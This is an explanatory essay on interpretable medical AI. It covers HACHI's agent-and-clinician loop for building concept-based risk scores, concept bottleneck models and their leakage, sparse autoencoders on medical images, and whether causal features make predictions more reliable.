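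The AI agent runs HACHI's inner loop alone. It extracts key phrases from every note, and a simple statistical model finds the phrases associated with the outcome. The agent uses these phrases and its general medical knowledge to propose an initial set of questions, then answers each one for every patient. For each question in turn, it proposes several replacements, answers them for all the patients, refits the sum with each replacement, and keeps the best one if it beats the current question. The agent went through ten such iterations in the experiments.

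In the outer loop, a small team of people reviews the result and changes the agent's instructions, the data or the rules for choosing questions, and then the inner loop starts again. The team working on predicting brain injury in children who had hit their heads had one emergency paediatrician, one clinical data analyst and three data scientists. They began with the records of 400 children with a brain injury and 400 without, and asked for a model with five concepts.

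| Round | Change before the round | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.92 |
| 2 | Remove children who already had scan results; ask about the patient, not the note | 0.90 |
| 3 | Require each weight to point in the medically expected direction | 0.90 |
| 4 | Give the two hospital campuses equal weight | 0.91 |

The 0.92 in the first round was misleadingly high. One of the five concepts was "brain bleed", which doctors normally discover from the scan that the model was supposed to help them decide on. But many of the children had come from other hospitals with a diagnosis already in their notes. Another concept was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard measure of consciousness, so the model was relying on the habits of whoever wrote the note.

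After the second round, the team noticed that a *normal* result on that scale raised the predicted risk, so they added a rule to reject any concept whose weight contradicted medical expectation. The same rule would have stopped the asthma pattern, although here the expectation came from the language model rather than a doctor. After the third round, the team compared the two campuses and found an AUC of 0.93 at Oakland but only 0.71 at Mission Bay, which had supplied a quarter of the patients. Weighting the campuses equally raised Mission Bay's AUC to 0.80 and left Oakland's unchanged.

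The final five concepts were unconsciousness (weight 1.58), altered mental state (0.73), headache (0.25), head trauma (0.08) and a normal gait (−0.22). PECARN, the most widely used rule for these children, had an AUC of 0.75 on the same notes, and a model built from an unrefined, one-off list of risk factors had an AUC of 0.88.

The second task was to predict kidney injury after general surgery, using 1,600 patients and ten concepts. The first round reached an AUC of only 0.60. The team noticed that the default instructions had led the agent to consider only the patient, although the type of operation often matters more. When the team allowed surgical concepts, the AUC rose to 0.70. They then asked for precise definitions, such as "anticipated blood loss above 500 mL" instead of the vague "high-risk surgery", and the AUC rose to 0.73. An established score reached 0.64 to 0.66, and a one-off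 list of 30 concepts reached 0.70.

AUC alone doesn't capture what the team contributed, because their most valuable change in the first task lowered it. Running the agent for longer did not significantly improve the results, so the gains probably came from the team's feedback. But the team could see on HACHI's web page how each model did on held-out patients, so their feedback could have become tailored to those patients. The kidney study checked for this by testing the models on operations from a later period. The second round's model had an AUC of 0.77 and the third's had 0.76, so the gain from more precise definitions did not carry over. Both stayed well ahead of the established score and the one-off list, at 0.67.

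The predicted risks need more work before anyone uses them. By design, half the patients in each dataset had the outcome, far more than in any hospital. That proportion affects the predicted probabilities, though not the AUC. Nobody has yet tried either model on patients as they arrive. In use, a doctor would answer the questions by examining a child, whereas in the study a language model answered them by reading what someone had written.

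Each round took the team one to two hours of review. *More Than "Means to an End"* (Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues, 2026), a reflection by people who worked on HACHI, credits its success to intermediate results that clinicians could judge without knowing how to program. It also notes that users can change the agent's general instructions but can't directly rewrite a concept that is slightly wrong.

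### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

Rudin, who argued for replacing black boxes with models that are interpretable from the start, also argues that this need not reduce accuracy. Her claim covers tabular data with meaningful features, such as age and blood pressure, but not raw images. One of her reasons is that for many such datasets, a large number of different models predict about equally well, and a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one. Finding that simple model is hard, and RiskSLIM is designed to do it.

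The pneumonia and readmission results fit her claim. Her own work with Ustun on the seizure data fits it less neatly:

| Model for seizures | Features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with decimal weights | 29 | 0.844 |
| 2HELPS2B | 6 | 0.819 |
| RiskSLIM score with extra rules from the doctors | 4 | 0.801 |
| Best rounded score under the same rules | 3 | about 0.75 |

Going from 29 features to four lowers the AUC by 0.043. This loss comes from shortening the model, since anyone with a calculator can already follow a sum of 29 terms. The table also shows that a developer who knew only the rounding methods would have estimated the loss at more than twice its true size.

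The doctors in that project willingly gave up some predictive performance. They chose a four-item score over a five-item one with an AUC of 0.816 because the extra item would have taken too long to check.

Recent larger comparisons give mixed evidence on whether interpretable models are less accurate. In 2025, Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on twenty standard datasets, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The same year, Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables, beat earlier methods by a wide margin on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Many medical datasets are that size. If additive models only match the older black boxes, TabPFN may be more accurate than they are. Neither comparison was specific to medicine, however, and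 a wide margin on a benchmark can still be a small one for a particular disease. Feng and colleagues compare HACHI with other readable models, so their results can't show whether black boxes are more accurate.

A hospital can at least measure the gap for its own task by training the best black box and the best readable model on the same patients, then testing both on patients from a later year. If they perform equally well, the hospital has no reason to choose the black box. Rudin's claim is plausible enough to make this comparison the sensible first step, but the black box will sometimes perform better.

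### When the black box wins

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy should come first when a readable model is less accurate. He points out that doctors have never had to understand how a treatment works before using it. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Theories about mechanisms have often been wrong, so he thinks treatments and models should be judged by careful tests of whether they work. On this view, choosing a less accurate model because doctors can read it means accepting avoidable errors for the sake of reassurance.

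The comparison with aspirin is weaker than it seems. Doctors trust aspirin because of what happened to people who took it, whereas an AUC measures how well a model ranks stored records. Aspirin also works the same way in a different hospital, but the X-ray networks that recognised hospitals instead of pneumonia performed differently when they were moved. London's argument is strong for a black box that has been shown to work in practice, for the patients and decision in question. Few models have that evidence, and high accuracy on test data can't replace it.

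In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that a prediction helps nobody until a doctor or patient acts on it, so a model's benefit depends on how people interpret and use its output as well as on its accuracy. A readable model could therefore help more patients than a more accurate black box. In an invented example, the black box detects 450 of 500 patients with a disease and the readable model detects 440. If doctors act on 80% of the black box's correct alarms and 95% of the readable model's, 360 patients get treatment with the black box and 418 with the readable model. Doctors would need to act on about 93% of the black box's correct alarms to treat as many patients as they would with the readable model.

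This argument depends on the 80% and 95% figures, which I made up. Experiments are needed to find out whether doctors do use readable models better, and they might show the opposite. Hatherley and colleagues also argue that if doctors simply prefer readable models, developers have a reason to build them, since an unused model benefits no one. That argument depends less on how well doctors use the models. London's side can answer that the preference itself needs to change, just as doctors got used to prescribing aspirin before anyone knew how it worked.

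Much of the disagreement goes away if both sides test the doctor and the model together and measure patient outcomes. This gives London the validation he wants, and the results would reflect any benefit of readability. But someone has to decide which models are safe enough to enter such a trial. For Caruana, even an AUC of 0.95 on a million patients is not enough, and he insists in his 2017 slides that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a model before anyone uses it. His requirement makes reading the model part of the safety check, whether or not it later helps the doctor at the bedside.

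Readable weights carry a risk of their own, because doctors could easily mistake them for advice about treatment. In HACHI's kidney model, minimally invasive (keyhole) surgery has a weight of −0.74, which roughly halves the predicted odds of kidney injury. Surgeons may be choosing keyhole surgery for healthier patients and simpler operations, so the weight isn't evidence that switching to it would protect a patient's kidneys, although switching might.

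## Can a model that reads images justify its output in the concepts doctors use?

Additive models and point scores start from features that already mean something to a doctor, such as age or a history of seizures. A colour photograph of a mole, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, is a list of about 150,000 numbers, none of which means anything to a doctor on its own. An additive model fitted to these numbers would give a useless curve for each one, because the same pixel falls on the mole in one photograph and on healthy skin in the next. Tilting the camera also changes almost every number without changing the mole. What a dermatologist calls an irregular border is a pattern spread over thousands of pixels. Neural networks do well on images because they combine pixels into patterns, but nobody chooses or names those patterns.

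A heat map highlights part of an image but doesn't identify the medical concept it shows, just as the bright spot on Ruth's X-ray didn't identify a disease. Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Train clinical AI to reason like a team of doctors*, accept that a map can expose an obvious mistake, such as a network that responds to a doctor's pen marks around a mole. But if the bright patch covers the mole itself, the dermatologist would have looked there anyway and now has to interpret the map as well as the mole.

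### Putting named concepts in the middle

Another approach is to make the network identify the concepts before it computes its answer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a general way to do this and tests it on 36,369 knee X-rays. The model first estimates ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, then computes the severity of arthritis from those estimates alone. The output is f(g(x)), where x is the image, g turns the image into concepts, and f turns the concepts into the output. The concepts are called a bottleneck because all the information that reaches the output passes through them.

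Each training image needs labels for the concepts, c, and for the final answer, y. With L_C for the error on a concept and L_Y for the error on the answer, the researchers compared three ways to train the model:

- *Independent* training fits g by minimising Σ L_C(g(x), c) and separately fits f by minimising Σ L_Y(f(c), y). So f learns from the radiologists' concepts and doesn't meet the network's estimates until the model is in use.
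- *Sequential* training fits g in the same way, then fits f by minimising Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y). This lets f adapt to the mistakes that g makes.
- *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ L_C(g(x), c)], where the inner sum runs over the concepts. A small λ lets g bend a concept away from its medical meaning whenever that improves the answer.

Koh and colleagues also tried the method on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The knee errors below are in grades, on a scale from 0 to 3:

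| Training | Typical error, knees | Wrong species, birds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat on the bird images but not on the knee images. The knees may be an unusually easy case, because radiologists use these same concepts to decide the grade, and few diagnoses have such a complete list of concepts.

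Concepts gave some protection against shortcuts. In another bird experiment, the researchers pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and switched the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, and the joint model got 48.2% wrong. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appeared against many backgrounds in training and the network was less likely to associate it with any one of them. A medical concept would also need to appear in varied settings. If every X-ray labelled "bone spur" came from one hospital, g could learn to recognise the hospital instead of the spur.

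### Correcting a concept

Elena, an invented patient, has a dark mole on her calf. A bottleneck model (its weights are invented too) estimates three concepts from a photograph and adds them up:

| Concept | Weight | Estimate from the photograph | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric shape | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.35 |
| Irregular border | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.00 |
| Several colours | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.60 |

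With a constant of −3, the log-odds of melanoma are 0.95, a probability of 72%. The dermatologist looks at the mole and finds that a hair was lying across its edge in the photograph. The border is smooth, so she changes its score from 0.8 to 0. The log-odds fall to −1.05 and the probability to 26%. With a heat map, she could have noticed the hair but not removed its effect on the prediction.

Her correction changes a number inside the model, not the mole itself. Koh and colleagues point out that such a correction can improve a prediction even if the concept, like Ruth's fever, doesn't cause the disease.

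On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. A program made these corrections without a doctor, replacing the model's estimates with the concept values recorded in the dataset, most of which came from a single radiologist. Since radiologists also use those concepts to decide the grade, the corrections gave the model much of the information that determines it. A tired doctor who sometimes corrects the wrong concept would reduce the error less.

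The benefit of correcting concepts also depends on how the model was trained. With all ten concepts corrected, the independently trained model was the most accurate, because its f had learned from true concepts. A joint model with a very small λ did slightly worse when given the true values. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that corrections don't consistently help on medical images that differ from the training data, which is where a doctor would most want to make them.

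### The argument from the team meeting

Banerji and colleagues base their case for concept bottleneck models on how hospitals treat cancer. A team of specialists meets to discuss each complicated case. Few of them can read both a CT scan and a tissue slide, so they talk in concepts they all understand, such as the tumour's site, stage and grade, or the patient's frailty. National treatment guidelines typically use these concepts too. Banerji and colleagues argue that AI should justify its predictions using the same concepts. If a model gets a tumour's stage wrong, the team will know at once not to rely on its prediction, and can correct the stage to get a new prediction.

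The article is a proposal and reports no experiment, and the comparison with a team supports only part of the proposal. When a radiologist says "stage II", the oncologist can judge whether that calls for chemotherapy, but she relies on the radiologist for the stage itself and can ask him what he saw. A bottleneck model is divided in the same way. The step from concepts to output may be a short sum that anyone can check, but the step from image to concepts is still a neural network with millions of weights, so the model as a whole is only partly interpretable. The team will notice a wrong stage only if somebody has staged the tumour independently. Otherwise, a confident "stage III" could make a bad prediction more convincing.

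Banerji and colleagues object to models that follow fixed medical rules, because these will fail in the cases where doctors most need help. Much the same objection applies to a fixed list of concepts, which won't cover every case. Their answer is to let the model also learn "unknown concepts", which are patterns in the data that affect the outcome but that the named concepts don't account for. The model then shows how much of each prediction comes from these patterns.

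Suppose an unknown concept adds 1.0 to the log-odds for Elena's mole, before any correction. The dermatologist can see that the named concepts alone give a probability of 72% and that the unknown concept raises it to 88%. If the named concepts had given only 10% and the unknown concept had raised that to 88%, she might order more tests or discard the prediction, as Banerji and colleagues suggest.

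Unknown concepts make corrections less reliable, though. Koh and colleagues warn that a direct path from the image to the output may also carry information about the named concepts. When the dermatologist corrects Elena's border, the 88% falls to 49%. But the unknown concept may also have responded to the hair, and the dermatologist can't remove that effect. In *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) try to supply the missing concepts using ones that already have names. Their model learns the concepts that experts labelled, plus others that it finds automatically in a collection built from the medical literature.

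### When a concept carries more than its name

Even a model with no unknown concepts can pass extra information to its output. If 80 of 100 melanomas and 20 of 100 harmless moles have an irregular border, someone who knows only whether each border is irregular can classify at most 160 of the 200 correctly, or 80%.

Now suppose joint training produces a network that gives "irregular border" a value of 0.9 for the 80 irregular melanomas, 0.7 for the 20 irregular harmless moles, and near zero for everything else. If we count anything above 0.5 as a yes, the network labels every border correctly. But f can set its threshold for melanoma at 0.8, and then it classifies 180 of the 200 correctly. The difference between 0.7 and 0.9 comes from something unknown other than the border.

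This is *leakage*. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best achievable from the true concepts, which is ten percentage points here. Leakage can make a correct edit harmful. Suppose a dermatologist examines one of the 20 harmless moles with irregular borders, agrees that the border is irregular, and changes the value for that concept from 0.7 to 1. The model had correctly classified the mole as harmless, but now classifies it as melanoma.

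High accuracy on the concepts therefore doesn't rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test that starts with the concepts least related to the diagnosis and adds the others one by one. At each step, it compares how well the predicted concepts and the true concepts predict the diagnosis. If the predicted concepts do better, they contain information beyond the concepts they are named after.

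The simplest repair is to round every concept to yes or no before f uses it. In the example, 0.7 and 0.9 both become 1, which removes the leak and the ten extra points of accuracy. Rounding also discards information about uncertainty, because 0.55 and 0.99 both become "yes". Another design gives each concept a list of numbers to recover lost accuracy, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that this tends to increase leakage.

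Leakage may be hard to recognise in a finished model. *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment* describes a model that classifies growths in the bowel. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of positive results that are correct, was 93.79%. Setting any one concept to zero changed the score by at most 0.8 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the model relies on many features together, as endoscopists do, but concepts that leaked into one another could also produce this result. If deleting a concept hardly changes the score, correcting one probably won't change it much on average either.

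A model can also predict a concept from the wrong part of the image. If doctors tend to draw pen marks around moles with irregular borders, g could learn to detect the marks and report them as irregular borders. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, tie each concept to a location in the image so that a doctor can check it, and report accuracy similar to that of standard bottleneck models. A map showing the location of one concept is more useful than a map for the whole diagnosis, because the doctor knows what she should find there.

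### Who labels the concepts?

Labeling ten concepts in each of 36,369 knee X-rays takes more than 360,000 labels, and most hospitals have nothing close to that many. But Koh and colleagues found that their sequential model, trained on about a quarter of the data, performed as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it. Collecting more labels per patient can therefore be worthwhile when patients are scarce, as with a rare disease or an invasive test.

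HACHI used a language model to find its questions and answer them from written notes, and several groups are now trying something similar with images. The largest attempt covered here is ConceptCLIP, from a team led by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. According to SmartX Lab's *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision–Language Pre-training* (2026), the team collected 23 million captioned images from open-access scientific articles. A program extracted standardised medical concepts from each caption, and the model learned to match each concept to the best-fitting part of the image, without doctors having to outline anything. A bottleneck model built on ConceptCLIP had an AUC 6.13 percentage points higher than the next best bottleneck model, and in some settings it matched or beat black-box models trained for the task.

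Those figures come from the team that built the system, which also acknowledges that the matching can settle on an artefact instead of the disease. Ma and Gilhuijs (2026), in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, are less optimistic about labels of this kind. They found that general vision-language models, used without further training on breast and lung images, could not reliably identify the fine details of a tumour. They instead combine a limited number of expert labels with prior medical knowledge, such as how often each concept occurs in malignant and in benign tumours. Starting the weights between concepts and diagnosis at medically sensible values helped most. The two results are compatible, because a model can outperform other bottleneck models on average and still be unreliable about the edge of a small tumour.

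### Finding concepts in a trained network

A hospital that already has an accurate image network may not want to replace it. Developers can look for concepts inside the existing network, but this has worked less well than training with concepts from the start. When Koh and colleagues tried to recover the ten knee concepts from an ordinary network, the typical error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. Even when a concept can be recovered, the network's output may not depend on it.

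The *sparse autoencoder*, a more recent tool, doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. An image network summarises each picture as a list of numbers, none of which means much alone. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which most entries are zero. A common way to train it is to minimise

(error in rebuilding the original list) + λ × (sum of the sizes of the new entries)

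The second part pushes the autoencoder to describe each image with as few entries as possible, so each entry tends to stand for one recurring pattern. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025), which uses the method on tissue slides, notes that this training doesn't guarantee that a person will recognise the pattern.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained autoencoders on two existing image networks, using 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans. For BiomedParse, a network built for medical images, ten of the new features kept 87.8% of the AUC achieved with the full list of 1,536 numbers. This was a drop from 0.907 to about 0.80, which is larger than the percentage suggests because guessing would already give an AUC of 0.5.

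To name the features, a vision-language model looked at images that strongly activated each one and wrote a description. A second copy of the model then had to pick that description out of five, and it succeeded for 70 of BiomedParse's 100 most coherent features, where chance would give 20. But no doctor checked the descriptions, which were mostly about the body part, type of scan and angle of view. The dataset excluded diseased patients, so the study can't show whether the method finds concepts that help with a diagnosis.

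*Mammo-SAE* (2025) examines findings closer to disease, using about 20,000 mammograms. Replacing a trained network's internal numbers with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them lowered the AUC for detecting masses and suspicious calcium deposits by less than 2%. The autoencoder therefore kept most of the useful information, but this result doesn't show whether a radiologist could understand it.

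Concepts can also come from radiologists' existing reports. Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, extracted 376,194 short findings from such reports and described each CT scan by how well the findings matched it. They trained simple models to predict 221 diagnoses in patients' health records and checked which finding each model relied on most. For 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression, it was the same phrase about calcium in the aorta and the coronary arteries.

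A radiologist could read the phrase and confirm that the calcium is there, but calcium is not evidence of a urinary tract infection. It builds up in the arteries with age, so the models may have been using it to estimate the patient's age. For 86 of the diagnoses, the researchers retrained the models using only findings that clinicians had specified as relevant. The average AUC was 0.751, compared with 0.741 before. The irrelevant findings had not made the models more accurate, so a test of accuracy alone would not have revealed that the models were using them.

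## How are causal features found, and do they make predictions more reliable?

Clinicians often want predictions to rest on causes. A doctor would not accept calcium in the arteries as a reason to diagnose a urinary tract infection, for example. In *Unremarkable AI* (2019), Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman described a small chart they had designed to show a patient's predicted survival. It would go in the corner of a slide at the meeting where the team discusses who should get a mechanical heart pump. At three American hospitals that implant these pumps, they interviewed nine senior cardiologists and surgeons about the chart, along with eight mid-level staff such as nurse practitioners. They came away with a sense that clinicians didn't want to see predictions at all unless causal factors lay behind them.

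This impression came from conversations about made-up patients, and Yang and colleagues don't count how many people shared it. When prompted, clinicians called the difference between predicting and causing "absolutely important", but they didn't make the distinction themselves and seemed to assume the statistics had accounted for it. Yang and colleagues give the example that seeing people carry umbrellas helps to predict rain, but taking the umbrellas away won't stop the rain.

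The clinicians asked about causes because they wanted to know which of a patient's problems they could fix before the operation, and that depends on what a treatment does. Researchers have a reason to look for causes even when nobody plans to intervene, because they expect a prediction based on causes to keep working when the patients or the hospital change.

### A symptom can predict better than a cause

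Here is a simplified diagram with four factors:

smoking → lung cancer  
lung cancer → cough  
chest infection → cough

Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 people smoke, and that 5% of smokers and 0.5% of everyone else have lung cancer, which makes 140 people. Of those 140, 80% have a persistent cough. So do 10% of the people without cancer, because of infections. (Real smokers also cough without having cancer, but the example leaves that arrow out.)

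A smoker has a 5% probability of lung cancer, and a person with a cough has a 10% probability. Smoking alone predicts lung cancer with an AUC of 0.76, and a cough alone with an AUC of 0.85. The cough predicts better because most people with lung cancer have a cough, whereas most smokers never get lung cancer. But treating the cough would not prevent any cases, while if nobody had ever smoked, there would be 50 cases instead of 140.

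### Three ways to find the causes

The most direct method is to draw the causal diagram from medical knowledge. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did something similar for diabetes, using published research to classify each feature. They accepted education, past smoking, sex and marital status as causes, and classed high blood pressure as an effect. Obesity was less clear, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. This method assumes that the experts are right and have thought of every important factor, including unrecorded ones. Language models may help. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, reports that GPT-4 could infer the direction of cause between medical variables, though it says such abilities are debated.

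*Causal discovery* algorithms work from the data instead. A common kind starts with a line between every pair of factors and removes the lines that the data don't support. In the example, it would go like this:

1. Smokers cough slightly more often than other people (13.5% against 10.4%), so smoking and coughing are associated.
2. Among people with cancer, 80% cough whether they smoke or not. Among people without cancer, 10% do. Once we know who has cancer, smoking tells us nothing more about the cough, so the algorithm removes the line between them. This is a test of *conditional independence*.
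3. Cancer and infection are unrelated in the population as a whole, but they are related among people who cough. Someone with a cough and no infection must have cancer, because the example has no other cause of coughing. Only two arrows that meet at the cough produce this pattern, so the algorithm can draw cancer → cough ← infection.

The line between smoking and cancer remains, but it has no direction. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) explains that a chain (A → B → C) and a fork (A ← B → C) produce the same pattern of independence. So the data fit "smoking causes cancer" and "cancer causes smoking" equally well, and somebody has to add that smoking came first.

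These algorithms also assume that two factors with no association have no arrow between them, although two real effects could be cancelling each other out. The best-known algorithm, PC, assumes that the data include every common cause of the recorded factors. A variant called FCI allows for hidden common causes but leaves more arrows undecided.

*Invariant prediction* compares hospitals. Suppose the figures above come from hospital A. At hospital B, 40% of people smoke, and infections are so common that 40% of people without cancer have a cough.

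| Share with lung cancer | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Smokers | 5% | 5% |
| Non-smokers | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| People with a cough | 10% | 4.5% |

Smoking has the same relationship with cancer at both hospitals, but coughing does not. The algorithm tries every combination of features, discards those whose relationship with the outcome differs between the hospitals, and reports only the features that all the remaining combinations share. This works only if the hospitals differ enough. If both had the same share of smokers, they would also have the same overall cancer rate, so a model with no features would not be discarded and the algorithm would report nothing.

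*Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (2023) applied this idea to the survival of seriously ill patients, comparing patients with different numbers of other illnesses instead of different hospitals. The combination of all the features failed the test, but age and cancer appeared in every combination that passed, which makes them plausible direct causes of the time to death. However, the method assumes that the number of other illnesses doesn't directly affect survival, and a doctor might well think it does.

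*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) built the same test into short, readable lists of rules. With a limit of ten features, these lists contained more causal features than ordinary rule lists on four of six datasets. Accuracy was not drastically different.

### Why causes should travel well

If smoking causes cancer in the same way everywhere, a model that uses only smoking will predict 5% for smokers at any hospital and be right. The general result, as Nastl and Hardt set it out, is that the causal weights are those that minimise the worst possible error:

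θ_causal = argmin_θ max_Q E_Q[loss(Y, f_θ(X))]

Here f_θ(X) is the prediction that a model with weights θ makes from the features X, and Q stands for every population we could produce by changing the features in any way, however extreme. The result holds only if X includes all the direct causes of the outcome Y and moving to a new population doesn't change how those causes produce Y.

The model with the best worst case may not be the best model in an ordinary case. To see this, train one model on smoking alone and another on smoking and coughing, both at hospital A, and then use them where infections are more common:

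| People without cancer who cough | AUC, smoking | AUC, smoking and cough |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (as in training) | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 40% | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 70% | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The smoking model's AUC stays the same however common coughing is among people without cancer, but it exceeds the AUC of the model with both features only when more than half of them cough. The two-feature model's predicted risks become inaccurate well before that point. When 40% of people without cancer cough, it still gives a smoker with a cough a 30% risk of cancer, but the true risk is 9.5%. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) describes a similar trade-off in another hypothetical lung cancer example, where a model without causal constraints had lower error on familiar data but higher error on new data than a model with them.

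### Sixteen tasks with real data

Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal features help with the shifts that occur in real data. They used 16 prediction tasks, about half of them medical. Each dataset had a natural division, such as race in the diabetes data, so they could train models on some groups and test them on others. They sorted the features by how certain their causal role was. "Causal" features almost certainly influence the outcome, and the outcome can't plausibly influence them. The "arguably causal" set adds features that may be causes, as obesity is for diabetes. These are some of the medical tasks:

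| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Hospital readmission | 46 | 42 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

In all 16 tasks, the models with all the features were the most accurate, within the margin of error, on both the familiar groups and the new ones. In seven tasks, the models restricted to causal features lost significantly more accuracy when the group changed than the models with all the features did. They lost less in only one task, death in hospital, because they predicted the more common outcome almost regardless of a patient's features.

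Five of the tasks had features that were probably effects of the outcome, like the cough. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant guess, and in two tasks they did extremely badly on new groups. But adding them to the causes improved accuracy on new groups in all five tasks.

The automatic methods didn't help the causal approach either. Invariant prediction returned any causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt tried it, PC in four of 14 and FCI in one of 14. PC also classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more likely a result. Neural networks designed to learn stable relationships did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

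A model with five features was unlikely to beat one with 7,491, and for sepsis the arguably causal set was nearly the full set, so comparing those two sets could hardly show a difference. But a developer who keeps only features that are almost certainly causes will end up with a similarly short list, and the study is good evidence against doing that. As Nastl and Hardt say, it doesn't refute the theory, because the theory assumes that the data contain every direct cause.

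### What defenders of causal features answer

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks where causal features had done worst. They found that many of the features labelled causal had some of the least stable relationships with the outcome, while many of the others were almost perfectly stable. If the labels had picked out a true and complete set of causes, the causal features should have been the more stable ones. They conclude that either the labels were wrong or there were unmeasured confounders. The three tasks concerned income, public health insurance and voting, not predicting disease.

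They also ran a simulation with one causal feature, x, and several non-causal ones, r:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

During training, s was 1. When s stayed at 1 in the test, the model with all the features performed best. When s changed to −1, which reversed every non-causal relationship, the model with only x performed best. That agrees with the theory, but a complete reversal is an extreme change, like a hospital where people with lung cancer cough less than everyone else.

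Reddy and colleagues attribute the result to hidden confounders. Suppose frailty affects both how active patients are and how likely they are to die, but nobody recorded it. If one hospital's patients are frailer than another's, the relationship between activity and death will differ between the two, even though activity does affect survival. Using a walking stick doesn't cause death, but it is a sign of frailty, so including it as a feature can make a model's predictions more reliable at a new hospital. In a simulation of this kind, a model with only the causal feature got the direction of that feature's effect wrong. Adding a feature that carried information about the hidden factor improved predictions in new settings.

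Either answer is enough to defend the theory, but Nastl and Hardt's practical point still holds. A hospital can't check that its records contain every cause of an outcome, so it can't know whether the guarantee applies. Nastl and Hardt argue that it is now up to those who favour causal methods to find real datasets where the methods succeed. They suggest predicting which patients with pneumonia would die outside hospital, the problem the Pittsburgh team faced. That would require records of patients treated at home, which the Pittsburgh data don't include.

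More recent hospital data show a similar pattern. In *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026), TabPFN explained 76.1% of the variation in how long patients stayed in hospital when it had all the features, and still explained 74.5% with a much shorter list of 21 that a causal discovery algorithm had selected. But three features that the algorithm selected from the combined data of several cohorts explained only 52%, and just 21% in another cohort. These scores show how much accuracy the selection loses, but not whether it makes predictions more reliable at a new hospital.

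### Using causes as a guide instead of a filter

Developers can favour causal features without discarding the rest. *Causal Regularization* (2017) did this by adding a penalty when training models to predict heart failure and hospital deaths. The penalty shifted weight towards features that a separate program had scored as likely causes, and the models' accuracy stayed competitive.

*CAFE* (2026), which isn't specific to medicine, uses an approximate causal diagram to decide which features to combine into new ones. In tests with artificial shifts, its performance fell only a quarter to a third as much as that of the best non-causal methods. Those shifts were designed to leave the causal mechanisms intact, which is the kind the theory handles best. On American census data, where the shifts weren't controlled, it kept 91% to 95% of its performance when the state or the year changed. These results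 are some of the better evidence for causal methods, and they come from a system that doesn't restrict itself to known causes.

Causal knowledge can also help when a hospital has data on only a few of its own patients. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) give a skin cancer example in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* A developer wants to use a model in a population with different skin tones. The cancer has two kinds of symptom, one that will certainly look different in the new population and one that may not. The developer trains two models on the large old dataset, one using only the cancer's causes and one that adds the symptom that may not change, then uses data from the new patients to choose between them.

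The number of new patients needed to choose between the two models is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between their errors in the new population. Halving the difference therefore about doubles the number needed. With too few patients, no method can choose reliably. Large shifts tend to produce large differences, so causal knowledge helps most when the new population is very unlike the old one. The proofs cover only linear regression.

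### Asking which disease explains the symptoms

Richens, Lee and Johri (2020), in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, used causal knowledge in another way. They kept all the symptoms but ranked diseases by how likely they were to be causing those symptoms, rather than by how probable each disease was. Suppose an elderly smoker has chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema, a lung disease, is common among elderly smokers, so a program that ranks diseases by probability may put it near the top. But emphysema is unlikely to be causing these symptoms, and a good doctor would think of angina.

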